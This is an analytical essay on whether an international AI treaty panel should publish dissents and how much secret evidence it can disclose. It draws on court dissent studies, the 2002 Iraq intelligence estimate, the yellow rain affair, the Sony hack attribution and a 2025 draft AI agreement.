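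Judges have long disagreed about whether to make their disagreements public. Learned Hand, an American appeals judge, wrote in 1958 that disunity "cancels the impact of monolithic solidarity" on which a court's authority depends. He thought that once people see that even the experts are unsure, they feel free to ignore the answer if they don't expect to be caught. Charles Evans Hughes, who wrote about the subject in 1928 between two periods as a Supreme Court justice, accepted that dissents weaken a judgment. But he did not want a top court to hide strong disagreement behind "merely formal" unanimity. *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone, 2014) quotes both men.

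In *The dilemma of dissent* (The Loop), the political scientist Daniel Naurin describes a trade-off in publishing dissents. Allowing them may improve decisions, because a majority that expects a public challenge has to sharpen its arguments. But a split vote may also make readers wonder whether the judges got the law and the facts right. The EU's Court of Justice publishes no dissents, so outsiders don't know whether its judges agreed in the Kadi case.

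### Dissents in the 2002 estimate on Iraq

On 1 October 2002 the US intelligence agencies delivered a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, of Iraq's weapons, which Congress had requested in September. According to its main conclusions, which the Federation of American Scientists has since put online as *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), most agencies thought that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

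The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. But it thought the known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a coherent programme, and it refused to predict when Iraq would have a bomb because it did not see such a programme under way. It also thought the aluminium tubes were much more likely to be for artillery rockets, noting that Iraq wanted very large numbers of them and had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret.

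The Energy Department, which had centrifuge experts, concluded that the tubes were probably not part of a nuclear programme. Yet it agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding one, presumably because of other evidence, such as attempts to buy magnets and machine tools. A count of the agencies that accepted this conclusion would have included the Energy Department without showing that it doubted the most important piece of evidence. Air Force intelligence dissented on whether Iraq intended its drones mainly for spreading chemical and biological agents.

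The State Department and the Energy Department turned out to be right about the tubes. Their dissents would have shown outsiders where the nuclear case was weak, although the two were not fully independent of each other, because the State Department's bureau relied partly on the Energy Department's engineers.

Publishing dissents exposes only the mistakes that somebody inside has noticed, so the dissents would have been less helpful on the rest of the estimate. The claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons was also wrong, but the key judgments record no dissent from it. A reader who saw agencies arguing about the tubes might even have trusted the chemical claim more because nobody had objected to it.

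### What the public read

Members of Congress had asked for a public version partly so that Americans would know about the reservations, but the version released days before the vote on authorising war left out the dissents. Officials had drafted it over the summer, before work on the estimate began, according to Dudding's *Spinning Secrets*, a study in the Yale Law Journal.

The public version stated that "all intelligence experts agree" that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. This was just about defensible, since the State Department's intelligence bureau did think Saddam wanted them, but few readers could have guessed that the bureau saw no compelling evidence of a programme. The Carnegie Endowment found that phrases such as "most analysts assess" had replaced the agencies' disagreements. The public version also omitted the box showing how confident the agencies were in each judgement,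 and it dropped "We judge that" from the opening sentence, which presented an opinion as fact. The Parliament of Australia later printed the key judgments with the missing words marked, and reviewers could make the same simple check on an AI panel's published findings.

Dudding calls this selective declassification. Officials authorized to release secrets show a limited set of material to a chosen audience for a political purpose, and intentionally leave a misleading impression. A president can't openly endorse a leak, but he can cite a declassified document and take credit for transparency. Dudding argues that such a release can be worse than silence, because people go on believing the misleading part after the rest comes out. In a 2014 poll, 42 percent of respondents still thought that American forces had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The public version can't be the only cause,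 since the administration made hundreds of other statements about Iraq.

Senators could read the full estimate in a secure room, but few did. The Washington Post counted six, while 22 told The Hill they had read it. Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, and Patrick Leahy both said the reservations in it led them to vote against the war. John Kerry used the public version instead and voted in favour. Dudding concludes that the omissions skewed the vote. This is plausible, but some senators who said they had read the dissents also voted for war, and those who chose to visit the secure room may already have been more sceptical.

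George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, later defended himself by telling The New York Times that "alternative views were shared" with the administration. That answers a complaint that he misled the White House, but most senators had already voted, without reading those views, when Powell mentioned at the UN that the tubes were in dispute.

The administration released the key judgments, including parts of the dissents, on 18 July 2003. By then it had invaded Iraq, and a former diplomat, Joseph Wilson, had just accused it of manipulating intelligence. Publishing the dissents helped the White House because they made the original analysis look balanced. A release in June 2004 left most of the estimate whited out, according to the National Security Archive (2006), a research group that had requested it. Fuller versions released by 2018 showed that the dissent on the tubes was five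 pages long.

If an AI panel published its dissents only after governments had imposed sanctions, they would not help a neutral state decide whether to join in. The panel would also have to stop the accuser, or its own majority, from writing the public summary of the minority's views.

### A dissent about unseen documents

The American dissenters had read the secret reports, but Awn Al-Khasawneh, vice-president of the International Court of Justice, had not seen the passages he complained about in 2007.

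Bosnia had sued Serbia at the International Court of Justice over the genocide of the 1990s. The court found that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, but did not hold it responsible for taking part. Some of the evidence came from partly blacked-out records of Serbia's Supreme Defence Council. Bosnia made two requests for unedited copies, and the court granted neither. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, recalled in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* that the court said it already had enough evidence. In its judgment, the court also noted that Bosnia had extensive documentation, especially from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia.

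*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh* (2007) called the court's reasoning "worse than its failure to act". Al-Khasawneh thought the hidden passages could reasonably be expected to shed light on the central questions of whether there had been an intent to commit genocide and whether the killers' acts counted as Serbia's. The court's statute let it call for documents and required it to take formal note of a refusal. Instead, the judges noted Bosnia's suggestion that they might draw their own conclusions, but did not draw any. Al-Khasawneh would have ordered Serbia to produce the full records. If it had still refused, he would have made it prove its innocence or inferred its guilt more freely, as the court had been willing to do with Albania in the Corfu Channel case.

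Although he could not tell anyone what was redacted, he could explain what the court had failed to ask for, why it mattered, and what the judges could have done about it. Readers can check most of this explanation against the statute and the judgment, whereas they would have had to take the State Department's word about secret reports.

Besides objecting to the missing records, he thought that the court required too much proof that Serbia had controlled the Bosnian Serb forces, and that the available evidence of Serbia's involvement was already "massive and compelling". So the full records might have strengthened his case without changing any other judge's vote. His dissent weakened a decision in favour of the accused, and an AI panel that cleared a state without seeing its developer's internal records could expect the same criticism.

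In the chemistry case, the accuser might refuse to let one panel member read the transcript. That member could still dissent on the grounds that the panel never questioned the testers or asked for the settings they used. Neither objection would reveal any chemistry, and a neutral government could ask the accuser about both. But the missing information might not have changed the finding, so such a dissent can show that the panel was careless without showing that its finding was wrong.

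### Public support for split rulings

Researchers have tested Hand's fear by describing court rulings to people and varying how the judges voted, with conflicting results. *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen, 2019) reviews the earlier American experiments. In 2005 James Gibson and colleagues described an imaginary ruling on Florida's ballots in the 2000 presidential election and found that calling the court deeply divided by party made little difference to whether people accepted the ruling. In 2009 James Zink and colleagues used mock newspaper articles and found that unanimity increased support, even among people who disliked the outcome.

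To compare narrow splits with lopsided ones, Salamone described rulings as unanimous, eight to one or five to four. The vote didn't matter to people who agreed with a ruling. Its effect on opponents depended on the subject. In a contract dispute, which few people had strong feelings about, opponents were more willing to accept a ruling if it was unanimous or had a large majority. In a case about privacy at work, they were more willing to accept it if any judge had dissented. On the most divisive subject, the vote made no difference. Salamone's explanation is that a dissent shows the losing side that somebody argued for its view.

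Bentsen ran a similar experiment in late 2016 with 1,085 Norwegians, who read about three invented rulings of Norway's Supreme Court. The rulings were on whether children could stay when the state deported their parents, whether employers could read messages on company phones, and whether quarrelling neighbours had to try mediation before going to court. One group learned nothing about the vote, another read that the judges were unanimous, and a third read that they had split three to two. Bentsen also varied which side won.

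The split vote raised acceptance of the ruling about children by about nine percentage points compared with no information. It raised acceptance of the other two by about four points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bentsen concludes that dissent can increase support, among supporters and opponents alike, by suggesting that the process was fair.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Unanimity also raised acceptance of the ruling about children, by about five points, and the difference between five and nine points is too small to show that a split court does better than a united one. A safer conclusion is that the three-to-two vote did no visible harm. The vote also mattered much less than people's own opinions. Among people who knew nothing about the vote, acceptance was 53 points lower for those who disagreed with the ruling than for those who agreed.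 *No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026) argues from three experiments that consensus can help the US Supreme Court's legitimacy only to a limited extent.

The judges in Bentsen's and Salamone's scenarios disagreed about what the law should allow. Readers might react differently to two chemists who doubt that a model's advice works, because their doubt suggests that an innocent state may have been condemned. Norwegians also have high trust in their legal system, and Bentsen found that people with a better opinion of the court were more willing to accept all three rulings. A new AI panel would not have that goodwill.

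### Compliance with split judgments

The best evidence on how governments respond to dissents comes from two human rights courts. Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen studied 1,272 orders from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, each requiring a state to take a specific step, such as paying compensation or changing a law. They estimated that a state had a 56 percent chance of complying fully with a unanimous order, but a 24 percent chance if a judge had dissented from it.

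The gap is large, but only 80 of the orders were split, and they came from 11 judgments against six states. The gap also appears only after the researchers control for the type of order. Most of the split orders were about money, and states pay compensation more readily than they change laws or prosecute officials. Naurin and Stiansen warn that a fairly modest unmeasured influence could account for the result. For example, controversial cases may produce both more dissents and more defiance.

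They found a smaller effect in 3,735 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. States typically took a little over four years to comply, but took about five months longer when at least one judge had sided with the government, and about eight months longer when three of the seven judges had.

Governments and their supporters quote dissents. When the House of Lords debated whether Britain should obey a 2005 ruling on prisoners' right to vote, Lord Scott noted that five of the 17 judges had dissented and said he found them far more convincing. Italy's Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that Italian judges have to follow only settled European case law, and listed dissenting opinions among the signs that case law is not settled.

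An accused state would quote a dissent from an AI finding too, but it might not have complied anyway. Russia rejected the missile finding, and China the distillation charge, without any dissent to cite. The dissent would mainly hurt the panel's standing with neutral states, some of which might use a split vote as an excuse to stay out. Those states would also benefit most from learning that two people who read the file were not convinced. If the panel withheld the dissent and it leaked after they had imposed sanctions, they would have good reason not to believe the next finding.

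### Voting rules for an AI panel

A unanimity rule would avoid published splits, but it would let any single member block a finding. Suppose each of seven members correctly recognises a breach 90 percent of the time, wrongly finds a breach in 10 percent of innocent cases, and errs independently of the others.

| Votes needed for a finding | Guilty states found in breach | Innocent states found in breach |
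|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 97% | 0.02% |
| 6 of 7 | 85% | under 0.001% |
| 7 of 7 | 48% | almost none |

A threshold of five or six votes would be better than requiring all seven. Unanimity would let more than half of the guilty states go while adding almost no protection for the innocent. Members who must agree may also settle on vague wording that each of them understands differently. In practice, the members' judgments would not be independent, because a good forgery could fool all seven, and then no voting rule would help.

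The panel should publish its votes on each disputed point as well as on the breach itself, so that the majority's finding doesn't hide doubts like the Energy Department's. But it can't decide whether there was a breach by counting the votes on each point. For example, a breach might require both that a transcript is genuine and that its chemistry goes beyond the textbooks. If one of three members accepts both points, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second, each point has a two-to-one majority, yet only one member believes there was a breach.

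Readers need to know who dissented. In eight of the ten Inter-American cases with dissents, the dissenter was a temporary judge whom the accused state had appointed. Readers can learn little about the evidence from such a dissent, but one from the accuser's nominee, like the State Department's dissent in 2002, is much harder to dismiss. Anonymous votes would defeat the purpose of letting India or Brazil nominate a chemist whose judgement its government trusts. Anonymity would protect members from angry governments, but named votes with long, non-renewable terms seem better. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights have served single nine-year terms since 2010, so they don't need to please a government to be re-elected.

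The minority should write its own public reasons. A security officer could remove secrets from them but not soften the wording, and would have to mark each cut. In the chemistry case, the dissenters could safely write that they had found the model's correction in a published paper, as long as they didn't name the paper. A doubt about the source is harder to publish. If a dissenter wrote that a disgruntled employee might have altered the transcript, the accused state would learn that an employee had supplied it. The dissenter might be able to write only that nobody had proved the transcript was genuine, and the majority might be unable to explain publicly why it disagreed.

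Outsiders would then have to decide how much weight to give an objection they can't examine. Practice cases with known answers could also help them decide. If the panel's five-to-two findings in these cases were wrong three times as often as its unanimous ones, a neutral government would have some idea of how much a split vote should lower its confidence.

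## How much can be shown, and does the reason for secrecy matter?

Outsiders can learn from published votes and dissents what the people who read a secret file concluded. A panel can often show outsiders part of the file as well. How much it can show depends on why the file is secret and who is asking. A recipe for a nerve agent is most dangerous if the public gets it, a company mainly wants to keep its methods from competitors, and a spy is most at risk if the government he is spying on sees the file.

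The table lists what a panel with the whole transcript could usually show each audience. It treats each reason for secrecy separately, although a real chemistry transcript would be too dangerous to publish whatever else it contained.

| Reason for secrecy | Accused state | Third parties | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chemistry is dangerous | The full text, which a few of its chemists read in a closed room | The full text for a few chemists they nominate, who report back without the method | The model version, the dates, the class of weapon and the chemists' conclusion |
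| The text contains commercial secrets | Its own developer's secrets in full; a rival's only through outside experts sworn to secrecy | The text without the secrets, and an expert's report on what is missing | The same shortened text, with more to follow once the secrets are out of date |
| The text would expose a source | The gist, without details that point to the source | The full text for governments the accuser trusts; the panel's assessment for the rest | No more than the accused sees |

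The last cell follows because the accused government can read anything a panel publishes, so a panel can't tell the public anything it is hiding from the accused. If the only reason for secrecy is that the evidence would reveal dangerous chemistry, the accused can see far more than the public.

### When the accused already has the model

The argument for showing the chemistry to the accused developer is that the developer could get the same answers from its own model. This is usually true, but there are several exceptions.

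The accused state is not the developer, and its defence ministry may never have used the model. A model that helps with weapons may also give a lot of wrong advice. The specialist's notes on the transcript show which advice works, so they may be more useful to a weapons programme than the transcript itself. The accused state needs those notes to dispute the finding. The panel could let the state's chemists read them without making copies, but a good chemist would remember the important part.

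The testers' questions can also be more sensitive than the model's answers. If the testers used a trick to get past the model's safeguards, it may work on other companies' models, including the accuser's. And if the developer has deleted the model, disclosing the transcript would give the accused information it no longer has.

If the model is open-weight, like Kimi K3, the public has it too, so publishing the transcript would reveal less. The transcript would still save a poisoner the trouble of finding the right questions.

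### When the accused must not learn the source

The accused is normally the last party that should learn about a source, but there are exceptions. The source may now be safely abroad, a later release of the model may allow a new test, or the accused may already have found and closed the security hole that an intelligence agency used. An agency that broke into one country's servers may also be using the same method on a neutral country, which would give it as much reason to hide the method from that country as from the accused.

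Withholding details to protect a source usually harms the defence more than keeping dangerous chemistry from the public. The accused developer's chemists can assess and contest the chemistry in a closed session. But if the date, version name and original questions are removed to protect a source, the developer can't search its logs for the conversation. A panel should therefore give less weight to a transcript it has altered to protect a source than to one the developer's chemists have read in full.

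Commercial secrets are the weakest reason to keep evidence from the accused, because the harm from disclosure is often temporary. Testers, for example, can write new questions after a case exposes the old ones.

### Yellow rain

One Cold War accusation shows what outsiders can do with a small part of the evidence. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its communist allies for use against rebels in Laos and Cambodia. This would have broken limits agreed in the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans chemical and biological warfare, and the 1972 convention against biological and toxin weapons. The United States made the accusation and also judged whether it was true.

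According to *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001), the American case combined refugees' stories, statements from defectors and prisoners, classified intelligence, and leaves with yellow spots in which a laboratory had found the toxins. Many of the refugees were Hmong, a people from the Laotian highlands whom the CIA had recruited during the Vietnam War. They described a yellow liquid that fell from aircraft and sounded like rain on the roofs.

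The intelligence was mostly secret, but the United States did not control all the samples. Refugees had also given samples of the yellow material to officials from Australia, Canada, Britain and other countries. In January 1982 a scientist at a British defence laboratory examined one under a microscope and found that it was mainly pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that scientists eventually examined at least 100 samples and found mainly pollen in every one.

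American officials disclosed the pollen in November 1982 and fitted it into their theory by saying the Soviets had added it so that the poison would lodge in people's lungs. One intelligence analyst called the result a "very clever, clever mixture".

Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, then studied samples from the US Army and from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist. Meselson had obtained some of his from Australian and Canadian government scientists. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. That would be very odd for a weapon made in a Soviet factory. Meselson and his colleagues described the spots to Thomas Seeley, who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and Seeley concluded that they were bee droppings.

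In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert watched a swarm near Chiang Mai drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more. The bees flew too high to be easily visible. The next month a US government team saw similar showers, one of which landed on the team's doctor and interpreter. When investigators showed refugees leaves spotted with bee droppings, some of the refugees identified the droppings as the poison.

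Meselson and Robinson took part in the dispute they describe. Tucker was more cautious and in 2001 still called the affair a "persisting mystery". Some refugees had described smoke or powder of other colours, which bee droppings can't account for. But government laboratories in six countries, including the United States, found the yellow samples indistinguishable from bee droppings. This removed the most tangible evidence for the accusation and made the interviews much less reliable.

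It did not persuade the US government, which repeated the charge in its 1987 report to Congress on Soviet violations (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987, *Yellow Rain*). According to Tucker, the government had still not retracted the charge in 2001. Documents released under the US freedom of information law from 1986 onwards helped Meselson and Robinson show that investigators had dismissed or withheld contrary evidence.

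The outside scientists were lucky that a leaf with a yellow spot is safe to share. A full transcript about nerve agents isn't, but parts of it may be. If the testers began with harmless questions, the panel could publish those passages and let researchers compare the style of the answers with the model's other writing. That might expose a crude forgery, but it wouldn't help them check the chemistry. The scientists also had samples that did not come from the accuser. Other governments would have them too if the accusation concerned a released AI model.

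### The Sony hack

In late 2014 hackers broke into Sony Pictures, leaked its files and damaged its computers. On 19 December the FBI blamed the North Korean government, citing similarities to earlier North Korean malware, but said it couldn't share everything because it had to protect "sensitive sources and methods".

Several security specialists found this unconvincing, because hackers copy one another's code and route attacks through other people's computers. Some of them suspected a former Sony employee. The US government went ahead with sanctions on 2 January 2015. A few days later the FBI's director, James Comey, said that the hackers had sometimes forgotten to disguise their connections, which exposed network addresses that only North Koreans used. This gave outsiders a better argument, but they still couldn't check it because he did not publish the addresses.

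Much more evidence came out in September 2018, when the United States unsealed a criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, whom it accused of belonging to a North Korean government hacking team. The complaint traced email accounts and pieces of code through several attacks.

The FBI may not have been able to publish all this in 2014, because investigators spent years collecting the evidence and the charges also covered later attacks, including the WannaCry malware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. No court has tested the evidence, because Park has never appeared in one. Still, the case shows that an accuser can add to a thin public account later. The United States could impose its own sanctions in the meantime, whereas an AI treaty body would have to convince other governments first.

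More detail helps only if it bears on the disputed point. In December 2016 American agencies published a report on Russian hacking during that year's presidential election, including malware samples and new details of the hackers' methods. But Banks (2017), in *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, points out that the report offered little forensic evidence that Russia was responsible. An AI panel could make the same mistake by publishing 50 pages about how a model works when the dispute is about whether the transcript is genuine.

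### A duty to give evidence that others can check

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr (2020) proposes that international law should require a state that publicly blames another for a cyberattack to give enough evidence for others to check the claim. Other governments, companies or academics could repeat the accuser's analysis, or combine the published evidence with their own. She thinks the evidence should show that the accusation is at least more likely than not to be true. A state that wanted to respond with force would need stronger proof.

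One of her reasons is that false accusations can distort the rules. Suppose one state falsely blames another for shutting down a city's power, then argues that attacking power grids must be acceptable because other states do it. Nobody can refute that precedent without being able to check the accusation. The same could happen with an AI red line if governments wrongly came to believe that their rivals were already ignoring it.

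Accusations made without disclosing the evidence also mainly persuade allies. In February 2020 the Czech foreign ministry condemned cyberattacks on Georgia that Czech allies had attributed to Russia. The ministry admitted that it lacked the main forensic evidence but said it had "no reason to doubt" its allies. A non-aligned government would be less likely to accept an accusation on that basis.

The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands hold that international law doesn't require an accuser to publish evidence. Eichensehr agrees that this is probably the law today, at least for cyberattacks that fall short of an armed attack, but she wants the law to require public evidence. The most obvious objection is that such a rule would expose intelligence sources. She replies that accusers have often published detailed cases without exposing sources, and that they can use evidence from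 private companies. Her paper *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* notes that accusations from outside government are often faster and more detailed than official ones.

Her rule might also lead to fewer accusations, since some accusers could not meet it. She accepts this and says a few credible accusations are better than many doubtful ones. The rule could be hardest on states with little technical expertise, so she suggests an international body could investigate for them free of charge.

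Her answer about sources is less convincing for AI. Security companies see cyberattacks because the victims are their customers, but no outside company can look inside a model that a rival state keeps in its own laboratory. If the only proof came from a spy, under her rule the accuser could raise the matter only in private while the state went on using the model.

For a released model, her rule would work with one change. The panel would give the dangerous questions only to approved laboratories in several countries, including some that are not allies of the accuser. The laboratories would then announce whether they got the same result. The public would still have to trust somebody, but it could choose among several independent laboratories.

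### What a panel can publish

A panel that has to withhold the transcript can still publish much more than two paragraphs. It can state the allegation in as much detail as the gist it gives the accused, quote the rule, and explain how it interpreted "working help" and "deploy". None of that would reveal any chemistry, and lawyers everywhere could debate whether the panel read the rule correctly.

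The panel should say what types of evidence it had, such as a transcript, a repeated test or the developer's own logs, and whether that evidence came from separate sources. The September 2026 advisory on distillation specified neither.

Whoever makes the finding should also say how confident they are and define the terms they use. An American intelligence guide that Eichensehr quotes defines "high confidence" as proof beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative. She warns that intelligence agencies may not mean the same thing by "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a court would.

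A single confidence level can hide a weak point, so the panel should give one for each part of its case. Suppose it is 95 percent sure that the transcript is genuine, 95 percent sure that the chemistry works, 90 percent sure that it goes beyond the textbooks and 90 percent sure that the developer had deployed the model. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all four are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.73.

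Each of the four parts sounds nearly certain, but the chance that at least one is wrong is more than one in four. If the rule requires all four, the panel should not describe the breach itself as nearly certain.

Next, the panel should list the innocent explanations it considered and say how it tested each one. The yellow rain investigators might have thought of bees sooner if they had been required to do this. In the chemistry case, the list would start with the accused's own objections, such as forgery, and should also include the possibility that somebody tried to frame the accused. In 2015, hackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" attacked a French television station and posted Islamic State propaganda, but investigators later blamed Russia.

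Finally, the panel should mark every cut, give the reason for it and say who has read the missing words. A reader learns much more from "Two lines removed because they describe a method; chemists from four countries have read them" than from a blacked-out passage. Cuts that protect a source are harder to label, since the label reveals that a source exists. The panel could use a vaguer label for those and have an independent reviewer confirm that the cut was necessary.

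Blacking out passages made documents less persuasive in experiments by Nyhan and colleagues, so a panel might prefer to publish a summary with no visible gaps. More people might believe the summary, but they would not know how much had been left out.

### The 2025 draft agreement

Drafters of possible AI treaties have thought more about keeping secrets than about publishing findings. The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American organisation that wants to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. The draft agreement would ban the largest training runs and put a council in charge, with just the United States and China as its initial members. A technical body would monitor chips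 and training.

The draft protects commercial secrets quite carefully. Before a medium-sized training run, a developer must show the technical body all its code and data, but the body's staff read them under supervision and inspectors can't take data away. Inspectors who visit a suspicious site may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, can get less intrusive inspections. The technical body must also protect whistleblowers' identities, revealing them only when "strictly necessary".

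Another clause requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, and says it may not "filter or withhold information" from them. The idea is that neither country would trust an agreement it couldn't verify for itself. But suppose an engineer in China tells the technical body about a secret training run there. This clause could send the engineer's report to the Chinese government even though another clause protects the engineer's name, and the draft doesn't say which takes precedence. An American agency with a source in China would have the same reason to withhold its evidence.

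The clause could also spread dangerous knowledge. The draft bans research into much cheaper ways of training powerful AI because these methods would make projects easier to hide. Proof that a laboratory had broken this ban might well contain the cheaper method, and the technical body would have to give that proof to both governments.

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a state accused by another member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can hold closed technical sessions, find a violation and call for sanctions. The articles on inspections and disputes don't specify how detailed the complaint must be, what evidence the accused may see or what the council must publish. Since the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Other countries would learn only what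 those two agreed to tell them. Scher and colleagues call their text an illustration and leave many details to later annexes, so negotiators could still require a gist of the evidence and add a rule on publication.

### When proof exposes more secrets

Even with those rules, a deeper difficulty would remain, because checking compliance might require information that a country keeps secret for security reasons. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on monitoring AI by the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare their large training runs. To check a declaration, an inspector might need to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how much data moves between them. The same information could reveal how quickly a country can gather computing power for a crisis, or which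 sites work for its military.

Daley argues that this can become a vicious circle. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less information, which leaves the other side less certain. Its politicians then demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI can make this worse, because it can extract more secrets from the same data, including data inspectors collected years earlier.

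He is writing about routine monitoring, but an accusation can start the same circle. An innocent developer may have to open its logs and training data to clear itself, and its accuser may be a government that wants to read them. If the developer refuses, it looks guilty. The accused can also use the dispute to extract information, by asking for one more detail about the evidence each time it receives an answer.

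Daley's main remedy, which he calls "filterability", is that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected party verify what the inspectors collected and kept. In the chemistry case, the panel could give the developer digital fingerprints of the testers' messages and ask it to search its logs for matches under supervision, so the panel would not have to read other customers' conversations. A match would be good evidence that the exchange took place, but finding no match would prove little, because the developer could have deleted the record. The method also wouldn't suit a transcript from a spy, since a match would lead the developer to the conversation.

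Daley admits that nobody has shown filtering can work across a whole agreement against a determined state. He proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test the monitoring methods, keep the sensitive details secret and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty.

His warning applies most to evidence that is mixed up with other secrets. The pollen in the yellow rain samples revealed nothing about American spying, yet it did more to test the accusation than most of the classified file could have. A panel should look for evidence like this before asking anyone to disclose their logs.

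Sometimes there won't be any evidence that can be disclosed, and governments will have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.
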